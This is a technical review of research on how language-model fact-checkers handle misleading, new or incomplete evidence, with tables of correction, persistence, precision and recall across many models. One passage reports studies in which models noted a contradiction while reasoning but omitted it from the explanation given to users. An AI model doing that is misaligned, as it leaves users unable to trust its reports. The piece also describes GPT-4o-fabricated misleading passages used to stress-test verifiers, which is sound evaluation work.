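The misleading evidence covers 10,866 claims from two fact-checking websites, PolitiFact and Snopes, and from QuanTemp, a collection of claims about numbers. Each claim came with a label and a piece of accurate evidence. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, made this evidence misleading by either swapping key names, places and dates for others of the same type or writing a new passage in favour of the wrong verdict. For the true claim that the US tax code rewards companies for moving jobs overseas, for example, it wrote that tax credits encourage firms to expand at home.

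Three people checked 100 of the misleading passages and found that 88% clearly pointed to the wrong verdict. The rest make a model look more resistant than it is, since keeping a correct verdict is easy when nothing contradicts it. Swapping names can produce such passages. In one example, a passage about American air strikes in Yemen in March 2025 was changed to describe strikes in Oman in March 2026, which could be true without affecting the original claim. Most models did resist passages with swapped names better than rewritten ones.

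A second set tests whether models accept news from after their training. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages for 2024 and 2025, with evidence from the linked Wikipedia articles. They kept only claims that a model had wrongly rejected from memory, because when a model guessed correctly, they couldn't tell whether it had reasoned its way to the answer or made it up.

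### Correction and persistence

PAVE's two main scores are shares of a model's earlier verdicts.

correction rate = wrong verdicts that accurate evidence corrects / all wrong verdicts

persistence rate = right verdicts that survive misleading evidence / all right verdicts

margin = correction rate − (1 − persistence rate) = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

The margin compares how often good and bad evidence change a model's verdict. A model that always follows the evidence, good or bad, has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its margin is zero. A model that never changes its verdict also has a margin of zero. The margin therefore works like d′, the measure of discrimination, while a model's overall tendency to change its verdict works like a threshold.

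The table gives the correction rate and then the persistence rate for the set with misleading evidence.

| Model | Right from memory | Confident | Uncertain | Published margin | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64% | 41% / 72% | 67% / 44% | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 44% / 56% | 60% / 49% | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 43% / 49% | 59% / 49% | 0.00 | +0.02 |
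| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 30% / 51% | 47% / 61% | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 26% / 72% | 27% / 56% | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 25% / 40% | 58% / 25% | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Llama3 8B | 61% | 31% / 30% | 40% / 33% | −0.66 | −0.36 |

The published margin is the sum of the margins for confident and uncertain claims, so the 4% of claims that GPT-4o mini was uncertain about count as much as the other 96%. The last column instead applies the formula to all claims together. DeepSeek-v3 still ranks first and Llama3 last, but Mistral and Qwen3 swap places.

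All seven models were less likely to correct a wrong verdict when they were confident in it, though the difference was very small for Mistral. DeepSeek-v3, Gemini, Mistral and GPT-4o mini kept more of their correct verdicts when they were confident, but Qwen3 and Llama3 kept fewer, and Phi-4 showed almost no difference.

A model's accuracy from memory is a poor guide to how well it will check claims against bad documents. Qwen3 judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, far more than any other model, but only 45% when given misleading evidence. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 64% to the same 45%. Qwen3's exact place in the ranking means little, however, because its persistence rate when confident had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 2 for DeepSeek-v3.

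Mistral's results are hard to interpret. It was right 15% of the time on a two-way choice, where guessing would be right about half the time. It may have been strongly biased toward one answer. In a side test of different answer words, the published agreement statistics imply that it gave about 92% of the claims the same verdict.

### Stubborn or credulous?

Sun and colleagues call GPT-4o mini, Llama3 and Mistral "stubborn", meaning that they often keep a wrong belief despite accurate evidence. For confident verdicts, this description fits Mistral, which changed 26% of its wrong verdicts and 28% of its right ones. GPT-4o mini was stubborn only when it was wrong, changing 25% of its wrong verdicts but 60% of its right ones.

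One possible explanation is that the misleading evidence was stronger. GPT-4o had instructions to write "convincing fake content" to support a particular verdict, while the accurate evidence was excerpts from web pages, some of which hardly bear on the claim. For example, one false claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The supposedly accurate evidence is that nearly five years had passed since he signed the law and that it was a blueprint for federal legislation. This would give a verifier that already judged the claim true no reason to change its verdict.

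In Bayesian terms, such an excerpt has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a well-written fabrication has one much further from 1. A verifier that updated perfectly could therefore have a negative margin. Sun and colleagues had people check the misleading passages but not the accurate ones, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

GPT-4o mini's results elsewhere suggest that it matters. With PAVE's accurate evidence, the model still misjudged about 27% of all claims, even if we assume that it kept every correct verdict. With search results on FactBench, it misjudged only about 10%. FactBench's claims are simpler, which could also explain some of the difference.

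Comparisons between models are safer because the evidence came from the same source for all of them, but each model's rates still cover a different set of claims, depending on which ones it got right from memory. Some of the samples may also be small. Gemini's shares of claims in the four states are 50.00%, 10.00%, 19.17% and 20.83%, which match 60, 12, 23 and 25 out of 120. If Gemini was tested on only 120 claims, its correction rate when confident is based on 23 of them and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

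The correction rate for uncertain claims is also hard to interpret, because the verdict on these claims varies even without evidence. On a claim about the national debt under Barack Obama, one model alternated between "refute" and "support" in all ten runs. Asking it again would have changed the verdict half the time. Some apparent corrections are therefore due to chance, and so are some failures to persist.

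The same model's resistance to correction can also vary between datasets. On PUBHEALTH, a set of health claims with more than two possible verdicts, accurate evidence corrected 74% of Llama3's confident mistakes, compared with 31% on the main set. Its persistence rate when confident was about 30% on both.

### Why true claims are easier to dislodge

Most of the models' confident, correct verdicts were refutations (86% for Mistral and more than 59% for each of the other models). Their uncertain but correct verdicts were mostly confirmations (71% for GPT-4o mini).

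The models seem to have been surer when they correctly rejected a claim than when they correctly accepted one. Their confident correct verdicts were mostly refutations, which could happen even with an impartial verifier if most of the claims were false. Sun and colleagues don't give the share of true claims in this set, and fact-checking websites tend to pick false ones. But an impartial verifier's uncertain correct verdicts would then be mostly refutations too, and the models' were mostly confirmations.

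A strict threshold would produce this pattern. Many false claims would be far below the threshold, so the model would reject them every time. The true claims it accepted would often be only just above it, where a slight change in the model's reasoning or the prompt can turn "support" into "refute". Recall would then be less stable than the model's ability to reject false claims. A misleading document would also overturn a correct acceptance more easily than a correct rejection.

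The more often a model is uncertain, the more recall is at risk. If 59% of GPT-4o mini's confident correct verdicts were refutations, the true claims it confidently accepted make up about 25% of the whole set. The true claims it accepted with uncertainty add only 1.3%, so losing all of them would lower its recall by about a twentieth. By contrast, at least 85% of Mistral's correct acceptances were uncertain.

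The same distinction affects how much recall accurate evidence can restore. If GPT-4o mini rejects a true claim in some runs and accepts it in others, its correction rate suggests that accurate evidence has about a 58% chance of correcting the error. If it rejects the claim in every run, the chance is closer to 25%. However, Sun and colleagues report correction and persistence rates only for true and false claims combined, so we can't tell from PAVE how much conflicting evidence changes precision or recall.

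### New events show recovered recall, not precision

The set of new events contains only true claims, and every model initially rejected all of them. Each model's recall therefore started at zero by design, and its recovered recall is the share of claims it accepted after reading the evidence.

| Model | Recovered recall |
|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% |
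| Mistral 7B | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 25% |

Because the set contains no false claims, it cannot expose a program that answers "support" whenever it receives a document. Such a program would score 100%, and precision is 100% for any model that accepts at least one claim. This makes Llama3's top score suspicious, because Llama3 also abandoned about 70% of its correct verdicts when the evidence was misleading. Gemini and Phi-4 may have been too cautious, or they may have noticed that some excerpts did not address part of the claim.

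Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept new knowledge more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. They support this with the odds that a model corrects its verdict. For GPT-4o mini's uncertain claims, these are 9.23 for new events and 0.35 for older claims. But the correction rates in the same table are 68% and 58%, which correspond to odds of 2.15 and 1.36. The counts of corrected claims agree with the rates, so the reported odds must be wrong.

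The rates still support the conclusion for GPT-4o mini when it was confident (54% for new events and 25% for older claims), but the order is reversed for Gemini and Phi-4. The comparison is also uneven, because the older claims include false ones that the models had to learn to reject. An earlier study in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests the opposite, at least for facts that models have seen in several versions. It reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute.

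### Larger and newer models

Sun and colleagues tested Llama3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the margin rose with size, reaching +0.50 for the largest. The 3-billion version resisted misleading evidence better than the 8-billion one, but it also resisted accurate evidence. Only the 70-billion version combined high persistence with a high correction rate.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) had newer models judge statements from memory and reported the verdicts on true and false statements separately. The statements gave closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and the false versions changed the figures slightly. The table averages the results across the three subjects, and d′ and c are calculated from these averages.

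| Model and reasoning effort | True accepted | False accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, low | 82% | 36% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT 5.4, medium | 90% | 39% | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, low | 71% | 46% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, medium | 91% | 57% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 82% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 86% | 16% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, which was strict on FactBench, GPT 5.4 was lenient, and more reasoning made it more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted true statements as often as GPT 5.4 at low effort but accepted half as many false ones.

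Davidson and colleagues also found that a model can hold two conflicting beliefs at once. They trained small open models on invented facts and then on updated versions with different answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify a claim, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, presumably because nothing in their training indicated that the old one was wrong. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a weaker version of this with the American singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that held the stated position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

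When a document contradicts what a model remembers, recent models mostly follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so 95% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 71% of the time for those it was most certain of, and Claude's figures were almost the same. Gemini followed the document about 95% of the time regardless of certainty, but only 12% of the time when instructed to rely on its own knowledge. PAVE prompts models to judge claims using both the information provided and their own knowledge, and a different instruction might have changed PAVE's rankings.

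A user may not learn of the conflict. According to *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), when reasoning, Gemini and two open models often noted a contradiction but then left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

### Comparing stability with and without evidence

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy that tries to detect bad evidence by its effect on the model. The verifier judges the claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, and each time the system records p, the probability of the answer "true". It then measures how much p varies between runs:

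H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

instability = H(average p) − average of H(p)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. If every run gives 60%, the instability is zero, even though the model is unsure. If half the runs give 10% and half give 90%, the instability is 0.53. The system uses the verdict from memory if the evidence raises instability by more than a cut-off of about 0.06 to 0.08. Otherwise, it uses the verdict it reached with the evidence.

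One true claim was that high school students arrested on campus are twice as likely not to graduate. The model answered "support" ten times from memory, with probabilities of about 99%, so instability was 0.001. When given a misleading passage, it answered "refute" ten times, but the probabilities ranged from 40% to 94% and instability rose to 0.224. The system therefore ignored the passage and kept the correct verdict.

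If the claim had been false and the passage accurate, with the same probabilities, the model would have been confidently wrong at first, and the passage would have corrected its verdict but left it less certain. Instability would have risen by the same amount, so the rule would have restored the original, wrong verdict. The stability of the model's verdicts from memory can't be used to prevent this, because GPT-4o mini's were similarly stable whether they were right or wrong.

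When a model is confidently wrong, the remedy can never do better than accepting the model's verdict after it reads accurate evidence. If the evidence fully corrects the model's error, that verdict is already right. If the evidence has no effect, the verdict is wrong with or without it. If the evidence only partly shifts the model toward the right verdict, the remedy's rule may undo the correction. The remedy also fails to stop misleading evidence that is convincing enough to produce stable verdicts.

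The remedy helps some models only slightly. Across accurate and misleading evidence, GPT-4o mini averaged 61.3% accuracy with the remedy and 61.1% when it judged whether the evidence was correct before using it. Mistral gained more, scoring 57% compared with 51% for the next best method. Qwen3 reached only 63%, although it had judged about 88% of PAVE's claims correctly from memory. If the test claims were similar, Qwen3 would have done much better by ignoring all the evidence.

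### Searching only when confidence is low

Another approach is to decide before searching whether the model needs evidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on two scores.

Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". To measure consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average contradiction. For the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that has learned the correct capital should name Canberra under both assumptions.

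| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree |
| Low | High | Work out what information is missing, then search for it |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly |

The combined score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On one set of scientific claims, using the combined score reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 24 to 13 percentage points. On claims that need several facts, it reduced GPT-4o mini's from 39 to 21, which is still large.

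The certainty formula also wrongly sets certainty to 1 whenever the two most probable words mean the same verdict. If a model gives "True" 30%, "true" 25%, "False" 24% and "false" 21%, the totals are 55% for true and 45% for false, but the formula treats the model as completely certain.

The system usually had higher F1 scores than FIRE, an earlier fact-checker that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 on a set of general-knowledge claims, where F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.66 for false claims and from 0.70 to 0.72 for true claims. If both systems gave every claim a verdict, the algebra used for FactCheck implies that correct rejections rose from about 6% to 30% of all claims, while correct acceptances fell from about 50% to 39%. Recall on true claims therefore fell by about a fifth, even though F1 for those claims rose.

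This system misses errors that the model is confident about. A model that firmly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia would give "true" a high probability and name Sydney in both sets of explanations. Both scores would be high, so the system would answer from memory without searching. PAVE's results suggest that such errors are common. If GPT-4o mini had searched only when its ten verdicts differed, it would have left 93% of its mistakes unchecked. Wang and colleagues use finer measures of confidence, so their system should miss fewer.

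*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in multiple-choice medical questions. On standard exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 78% to 89% of the time, but giving it documents hardly improved its accuracy. On specialist questions, documents raised its accuracy from 15% to 26%, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When sampled several times, the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Some larger 2026 models did no better. On specialist questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only 41% of the time.

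She and colleagues recommend always retrieving documents when nobody knows how well calibrated the model is in the subject. For a fact-checker, the best choice also depends on how often the documents are right. PAVE's rates give a rough break-even point for searching on claims about which the model is confident. Let a be the share of searches that return accurate evidence, and assume that the rest return misleading evidence. Searching corrects more verdicts than it spoils when

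a × (confident wrong verdicts corrected) > (1 − a) × (confident right verdicts overturned)

For GPT-4o mini, accurate evidence would correct confident mistakes on 8.4% of all claims, and misleading evidence would overturn confident correct verdicts on 36.9%. Searching would therefore improve accuracy only if at least 81% of searches returned accurate evidence. The threshold is 57% for DeepSeek-v3, which was less swayed by misleading evidence, and 93% for Qwen3, which had few mistakes to correct and many correct verdicts that could be overturned. If PAVE's fabrications are more persuasive than the misinformation that a search usually finds, the real thresholds are lower.

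## When the evidence is incomplete and the model fills the gap from memory

PAVE's misleading passages pointed to the wrong verdict. Search results can also be accurate and relevant but not settle the claim. A verifier asked whether such a text supports the claim should answer no, even if the claim is true. In this section, precision is the share of "supported" verdicts that the text justifies, and recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier recognises as supported. A false acceptance is therefore a claim that the verifier judges supported when the text does not support it, whether or not the claim is true.

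### Right about the world, wrong about the text

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested verifiers with the claim that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Three sentences together support it:

- The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.
- A hemisphere of the earth is a place.
- A place in summer has the most sunlight.

Given only the sentence that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth as evidence, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama3.1 8B judged that the claim follows from it, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small classifier judged that it doesn't.

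Suppose a verifier gives the claim a prior of 99%. The sentence would be just as true if the hemisphere had its most sunlight in winter, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 99%. Accepting the claim is right if the question is whether it is true, but wrong if the question is whether the text supports it, because all of the confidence came from the prior.

### InteGround's four kinds of evidence

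The InteGround test, published in September 2025, contains 1,625 claims from four sources. EntailmentBank supplies 340 simple science facts, and WiCE 285 claims with evidence such as news articles. Cheng and colleagues also took 500 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that take several facts to answer, and had a language model turn every question and its correct answer into a statement. On average, a claim needs between three and five pieces of evidence.

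The verifiers saw the claims with four kinds of evidence:

- complete evidence, with every piece the claim needs;
- redundant evidence, with every needed piece plus some distracting ones;
- incomplete evidence, with only some of the needed pieces;
- uninformative evidence, a random selection that includes distracting pieces and lacks at least one needed piece.

The right verdict is "entailment" for complete and redundant evidence and "not entailment" for the other two kinds. The four kinds count equally, so the evidence supports the claim in half of the cases.

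Six of the verifiers were language models from 2024, prompted to judge "based solely on" the evidence. The other two were versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained specifically to recognise entailment. The table gives precision and then recall, in percent.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 84 / 87 | 97 / 53 | 92 / 81 | 89 / 49 |
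| DeBERTa xxlarge | 87 / 76 | 97 / 44 | 94 / 79 | 95 / 35 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 57 / 96 | 64 / 88 | 74 / 83 | 78 / 38 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 59 / 98 | 72 / 83 | 81 / 87 | 84 / 55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56 / 97 | 78 / 85 | 82 / 80 | 85 / 32 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 59 / >99 | 80 / 84 | 79 / 85 | 83 / 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 / 85 | 96 / 42 | 95 / 67 | 95 / 29 |
| GPT-4o | 64 / 97 | 88 / 66 | 84 / 84 | 83 / 50 |

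The classifiers had high precision on every dataset but missed about half or more of the supported claims in WiCE and MuSiQue. Most of the language models accepted nearly every supported claim in EntailmentBank, but also many unsupported ones. The next table shows how often some of the verifiers judged an EntailmentBank claim supported, for each kind of evidence.

| Verifier | Complete | Redundant | Incomplete | Uninformative |
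|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 87% | 87% | 21% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 97% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 96% | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | >99% | 99% | 83% | 57% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models "rationalize" incomplete evidence with their own knowledge. They also find that extra evidence does little harm, which is true for most of the verifiers. However, the larger DeBERTa recognised 44% of the supported MuSiQue claims with complete evidence and only 27% when distracting paragraphs were added.

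Each kind of verifier behaved differently depending on the source. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the EntailmentBank claims with incomplete evidence, but only 15% to 25% of those from the other sources. Discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the published acceptance rates, show what changed between sources.

| d′ / c | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / +1.0 | 2.3 / +0.3 | 1.5 / +0.8 |
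| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 / −0.1 | 1.9 / +1.2 | 2.2 / +0.7 | 1.6 / +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 / −1.0 | 1.8 / +0.5 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.3 / +0.6 |

The classifier was somewhat better than GPT-4o at telling supported claims from unsupported ones on every source. The two differed more in how strict they were about accepting claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least as strict as the classifier. So only certain models filled gaps from memory, and only on certain material.

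GPT-4o's threshold was lowest for the science facts in EntailmentBank. It almost certainly believed these already, which may explain the low threshold. It is less likely to have known, for example, the HotpotQA claim about which film featured a certain actor as a hotel manager. Cheng and colleagues instead point to EntailmentBank's simpler language. Because its claims are both simpler and more familiar than the others, the two explanations can't be separated using these results.

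### Would a careful reader agree with the labels?

Some of the verdicts counted as false acceptances on EntailmentBank are arguably reasonable. If the only missing sentence is that a hemisphere is a place, InteGround labels the evidence incomplete, but most people would assume that fact without noticing and say that the text supports the claim. But Claude 3 Sonnet also accepted the sunlight claim when the only evidence was that certain words for sunlight and daylight are synonyms, so not all of these verdicts are reasonable.

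The labels can also mark a claim as supported when the passage doesn't support it. One MuSiQue claim is that the makers of the Acura Legend and the Scion xB (Honda and Toyota), along with Nissan, opened US assembly plants in 1981. The supporting passage says that the three companies opened plants a decade after the 1973 oil crisis, and gives 1981 as the year of some export restraints. A verifier that rejects this claim has read the passage correctly but is scored as having missed a supported claim.

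Every claim in InteGround has evidence that is supposed to support it, so we can treat all the claims as true. We can then rescore the same EntailmentBank verdicts using labels that record whether each claim is true.

| Precision / recall | Labels record support | Labels record truth |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa xlarge | 84% / 87% | 100% / 52% |
| GPT-4o | 64% / 97% | 100% / 76% |

The classifier has a higher F1 score than GPT-4o when claims are labeled by whether the evidence supports them, but a lower one when they are labeled by whether they are true. The 100% precision means little because there are no false claims to accept.

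### Stricter prompts and a second opinion

Cheng and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o stricter with two longer prompts. In one, they gave it a checklist for judging whether the evidence was relevant, complete and free of repetition. In the other, they asked it to work out step by step what was missing. On EntailmentBank, the checklist cut the share of incomplete evidence that GPT-4o accepted from 66% to 37%. Precision rose from 64% to 77%, and recall fell from 97% to 86%. The checklist made GPT-4o less likely to answer "entailment" (c rose from −1.0 to −0.2) but no better at identifying when that answer was justified (d′ stayed at about 1.8).

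Whether the checklist helps depends on how strict the model was without it. F1 on EntailmentBank rose from 77% to 81%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that complex prompts did not outperform the basic one. On WiCE, where GPT-4o was already strict, the checklist lowered recall from 66% to 47% and F1 from 75% to 64%.

Another remedy combined the two kinds of verifier. Cheng and colleagues put a DeBERTa classifier's verdict into the language model's prompt "for your reference". Averaged over the four sources, this again mostly made the language models stricter. They got better at rejecting incomplete and uninformative evidence and worse at recognising complete and redundant evidence.

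A simpler combination would accept a claim only if both verifiers accept it, and we can calculate limits on its performance from the published rates. It would be worthwhile with GPT-4o and DeBERTa xlarge on EntailmentBank, where false acceptances would fall from GPT-4o's 56% to at most 16% and recall would be between 84% and 87%. But on MuSiQue, each verifier recognises only about half of the supported claims, so recall couldn't exceed 49% and could be far lower.

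*When Citations Mislead* (2026), a test of verifiers on legal claims, recommends majority votes or chains of verifiers, because at least some models get most of the hard claims right. But a majority vote is correct only when most of the models are right about the claim. In FactCheck, where models often made the same mistakes, voting added little or nothing to the best model's accuracy.

### Why a familiar statement passes as supported

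McKenna, Li and colleagues proposed a mechanism for such errors before InteGround, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). If a claim appears in a model's training text, the model tends to judge that the claim follows from whatever text it is given. They called this "attestation bias" and tested for it in GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, all long obsolete.

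They took pairs of short sentences, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and replaced the relation in the first sentence with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The second sentence no longer follows, so a model that still answers "entailment" is nearly always wrong, although a manual check found that about 10% of the altered pairs were still valid. Separately, they asked each model whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown.

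| GPT-3.5, random first sentence | Judged entailed if the model had called it true | Judged entailed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41% | 19% |
| Told to ignore whether statements are true | 39% | 18% |

GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to accept an unsupported sentence if it considered the sentence true. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore truth slightly lowered its acceptance rates for both the sentences it considered true and the others, but left the ratio unchanged. With either prompt, the odds of wrongly accepting a sentence were three times as high if the model considered it true. So the instruction made the model slightly stricter in general but did not remove the influence of memory, much like InteGround's checklist.

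Memory affects recall too. McKenna and colleagues changed the names in each pair of statements but kept the logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if India becomes Helsinki and rice becomes Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the valid pairs with the original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones, while its precision stayed between 62% and 69%. Some of its original recall must therefore have come from remembering the statements, and the names seem to have helped it retrieve them. Surprisingly, common names lowered recall more than rare ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the harder it is for the model to draw new conclusions about it.

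On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5's overall performance was 85 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 11 when it pointed to the wrong one. A smaller test of GPT-4 showed the same trend.

Later studies support parts of this account:

- *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) hid the names in claims that a model was checking from memory. The model went from confidently accepting some true claims to rejecting them. Accuracy changed by only about three percentage points, because recall on true claims and recall on false ones moved in opposite directions. Hiding a name also removes information, which could explain some of the drop. But a comparison model that had nothing to remember became more inclined to say "true" when the names disappeared, so the placeholders alone don't explain the rejections.
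- *When Citations Mislead* found models accepting legally accurate claims that were not in the statute they were given. In one case, the claim used the terms "leaving the scene" and "personal injury", which the statute did not. The benchmark counts this as unsupported even if the claim reflects what the statute means in practice. A lawyer might call it a fair paraphrase, so part of the disagreement is about how strict a support rule should be.

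McKenna and colleagues also found that models accepted unsupported claims more readily when the claim used more common words than the text, a bias that doesn't depend on the model remembering the claim. This shortcut often works. For example, "sprint" entails the more common word "run", but "run" doesn't entail "sprint". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found the same bias in a range of models and reported that training them on entailment datasets made it stronger. Specialised training therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, even if InteGround's classifiers were less prone to filling gaps.

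As a remedy, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) has the model write factual variants of a question, then combines its answers to all of them. If familiarity helps every variant equally, it should affect the combined verdict less.

### A verifier that demanded direct proof

The opposite failure appears in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024). Adam and Kliegr wanted every verdict to point to a passage a person could check. They told Llama 3 70B to use only the text it was given and to choose one of three answers: the text contains direct proof, it contains some indications, or the statement can't be inferred. Only "direct proof" counted as confirmation.

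The test used 1,719 true statements about genes, chemicals and diseases, each with the abstract of its source paper, and 1,719 false statements made by swapping in a different object of the same type.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 764 | 955 |
| False statement | 107 | 1,612 |

Precision was 88% and recall was 44%. False rejections outnumbered false acceptances nine to one, with a d′ of 1.4 and a c of +0.8. (Adam and Kliegr describe the missing 12% of precision as a false positive rate, but the verifier confirmed only 6% of the false statements.)

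The abstracts contained the true statements, so missing evidence doesn't explain the low recall. Adam and Kliegr found that the model sometimes overlooked the relation or treated a reworded name as a different thing. Counting "some indications" as a rejection must also have lowered recall. The wording of the relation seems to have mattered too. The model confirmed 58% of the true statements about positive correlations but only 25% of those about negative ones, and 13% of those about a negative correlation between a chemical and a disease. A medical abstract is more likely to say that a drug relieves a disease than that the two are negatively correlated, and a verifier looking for direct proof may not make the connection.

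A small classifier from the same family as InteGround's did much worse, confirming at most 6% of the true statements. It read each abstract one sentence at a time, so it couldn't recognise a relation spread over two sentences.

Llama 3 70B was far less strict with everyday language. Adam and Kliegr tested three Llama models on 1,000 pairs of ordinary sentences, using a similar prompt with one example of each answer.

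| Model | Entailed sentences recognised | Neither entailed nor contradicted, but judged entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 12% |

The larger models recognised no more of the valid sentences, but they accepted far fewer that the text left open.

The instruction did not always prevent gap-filling, either. In a small trial on Wikidata statements, GPT-4 had to judge whether a newspaper paragraph about the chemistry of bioluminescence showed that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence. It noted that the paragraph didn't mention phosphorescence, explained from memory how phosphorescence works, and concluded that the statement could be inferred. The statement is true, but anyone who checked the reference would find no support for it there.

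Adam and Kliegr consider a recall of 44% satisfactory, since a statement usually has several possible sources and needs only one confirmation. If the verifier judged three sources independently, it would confirm about 83% of the true statements, but its false-acceptance rate would rise from 6% to about 17% because it would also have three chances to confirm each false statement. The gain in recall would probably be smaller, because a model that misreads a name or relation in one source may well misread it in the next.

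### How silence becomes a false rejection

A verifier that has to find its own sources can fail to confirm a true claim before the model reads anything. To check whether Václav Havel had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, Adam and Kliegr's system opened the top five search results. It couldn't read two of them because they were PDFs, but two of the other three confirmed the prize. If only the PDFs had confirmed it, the system would have left a true claim unconfirmed even if it had read the other pages correctly.

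Let s be the share of true claims for which the search finds enough evidence. Let r be the share of those that the verifier accepts, and g the share of the others that it accepts anyway. Then

share of true claims accepted = s × r + (1 − s) × g

Suppose the search succeeds for 60% of true claims. A model that reads perfectly and never fills a gap (r = 1, g = 0) would accept 60% of them. With the rates from EntailmentBank, DeBERTa xlarge would accept 59% and GPT-4o 81%. Filling gaps raises recall on true claims, but it would also lead a model to accept more of the widely repeated falsehoods it learned as fact.

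The 40% that the perfect reader turned down become false rejections only if someone treats "not supported" as "false".

### Two systems with a verdict for silence

*LLMpedia* prevents this with a rule that silence never counts as refutation. If the judge still explains a "refuted" verdict with a phrase such as "does not mention", a program changes the verdict to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the refutations.

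GPT-4.1 nano checked articles that GPT-5 mini had written from memory. For a random sample of subjects with a Wikipedia page, it judged 68.4% of the claims supported and 1.2% refuted, and found too little evidence to decide on 30.5%. Counting the undecided claims as refuted would raise the share of "false" claims to about 32%.

That figure would also depend heavily on how obscure the subject was. The articles form a chain, with each one leading to new subjects. Two steps from the starting article, 14% of the claims had insufficient evidence, and six steps away 43% did. The refuted share stayed at about 1%. With a two-way judge, the measured error rate would have risen from 15% to 44%, even though the main change may have been that Wikipedia had less information on the subjects.

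The true share of false claims is probably higher than 1.2%, though. Wikipedia is also less likely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, so some of the "insufficient" claims must be false. And LLMpedia doesn't include a run without the rule, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown.

Even with the rule, "refuted" was the least reliable verdict. A person reviewed 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and the published agreement rate implies that they disagreed with 18% of the refutations. But the same review lists only 24 refuted claims in total, so the reviewer must have rejected at least 9 of the judge's 33 refutations, or 27%.

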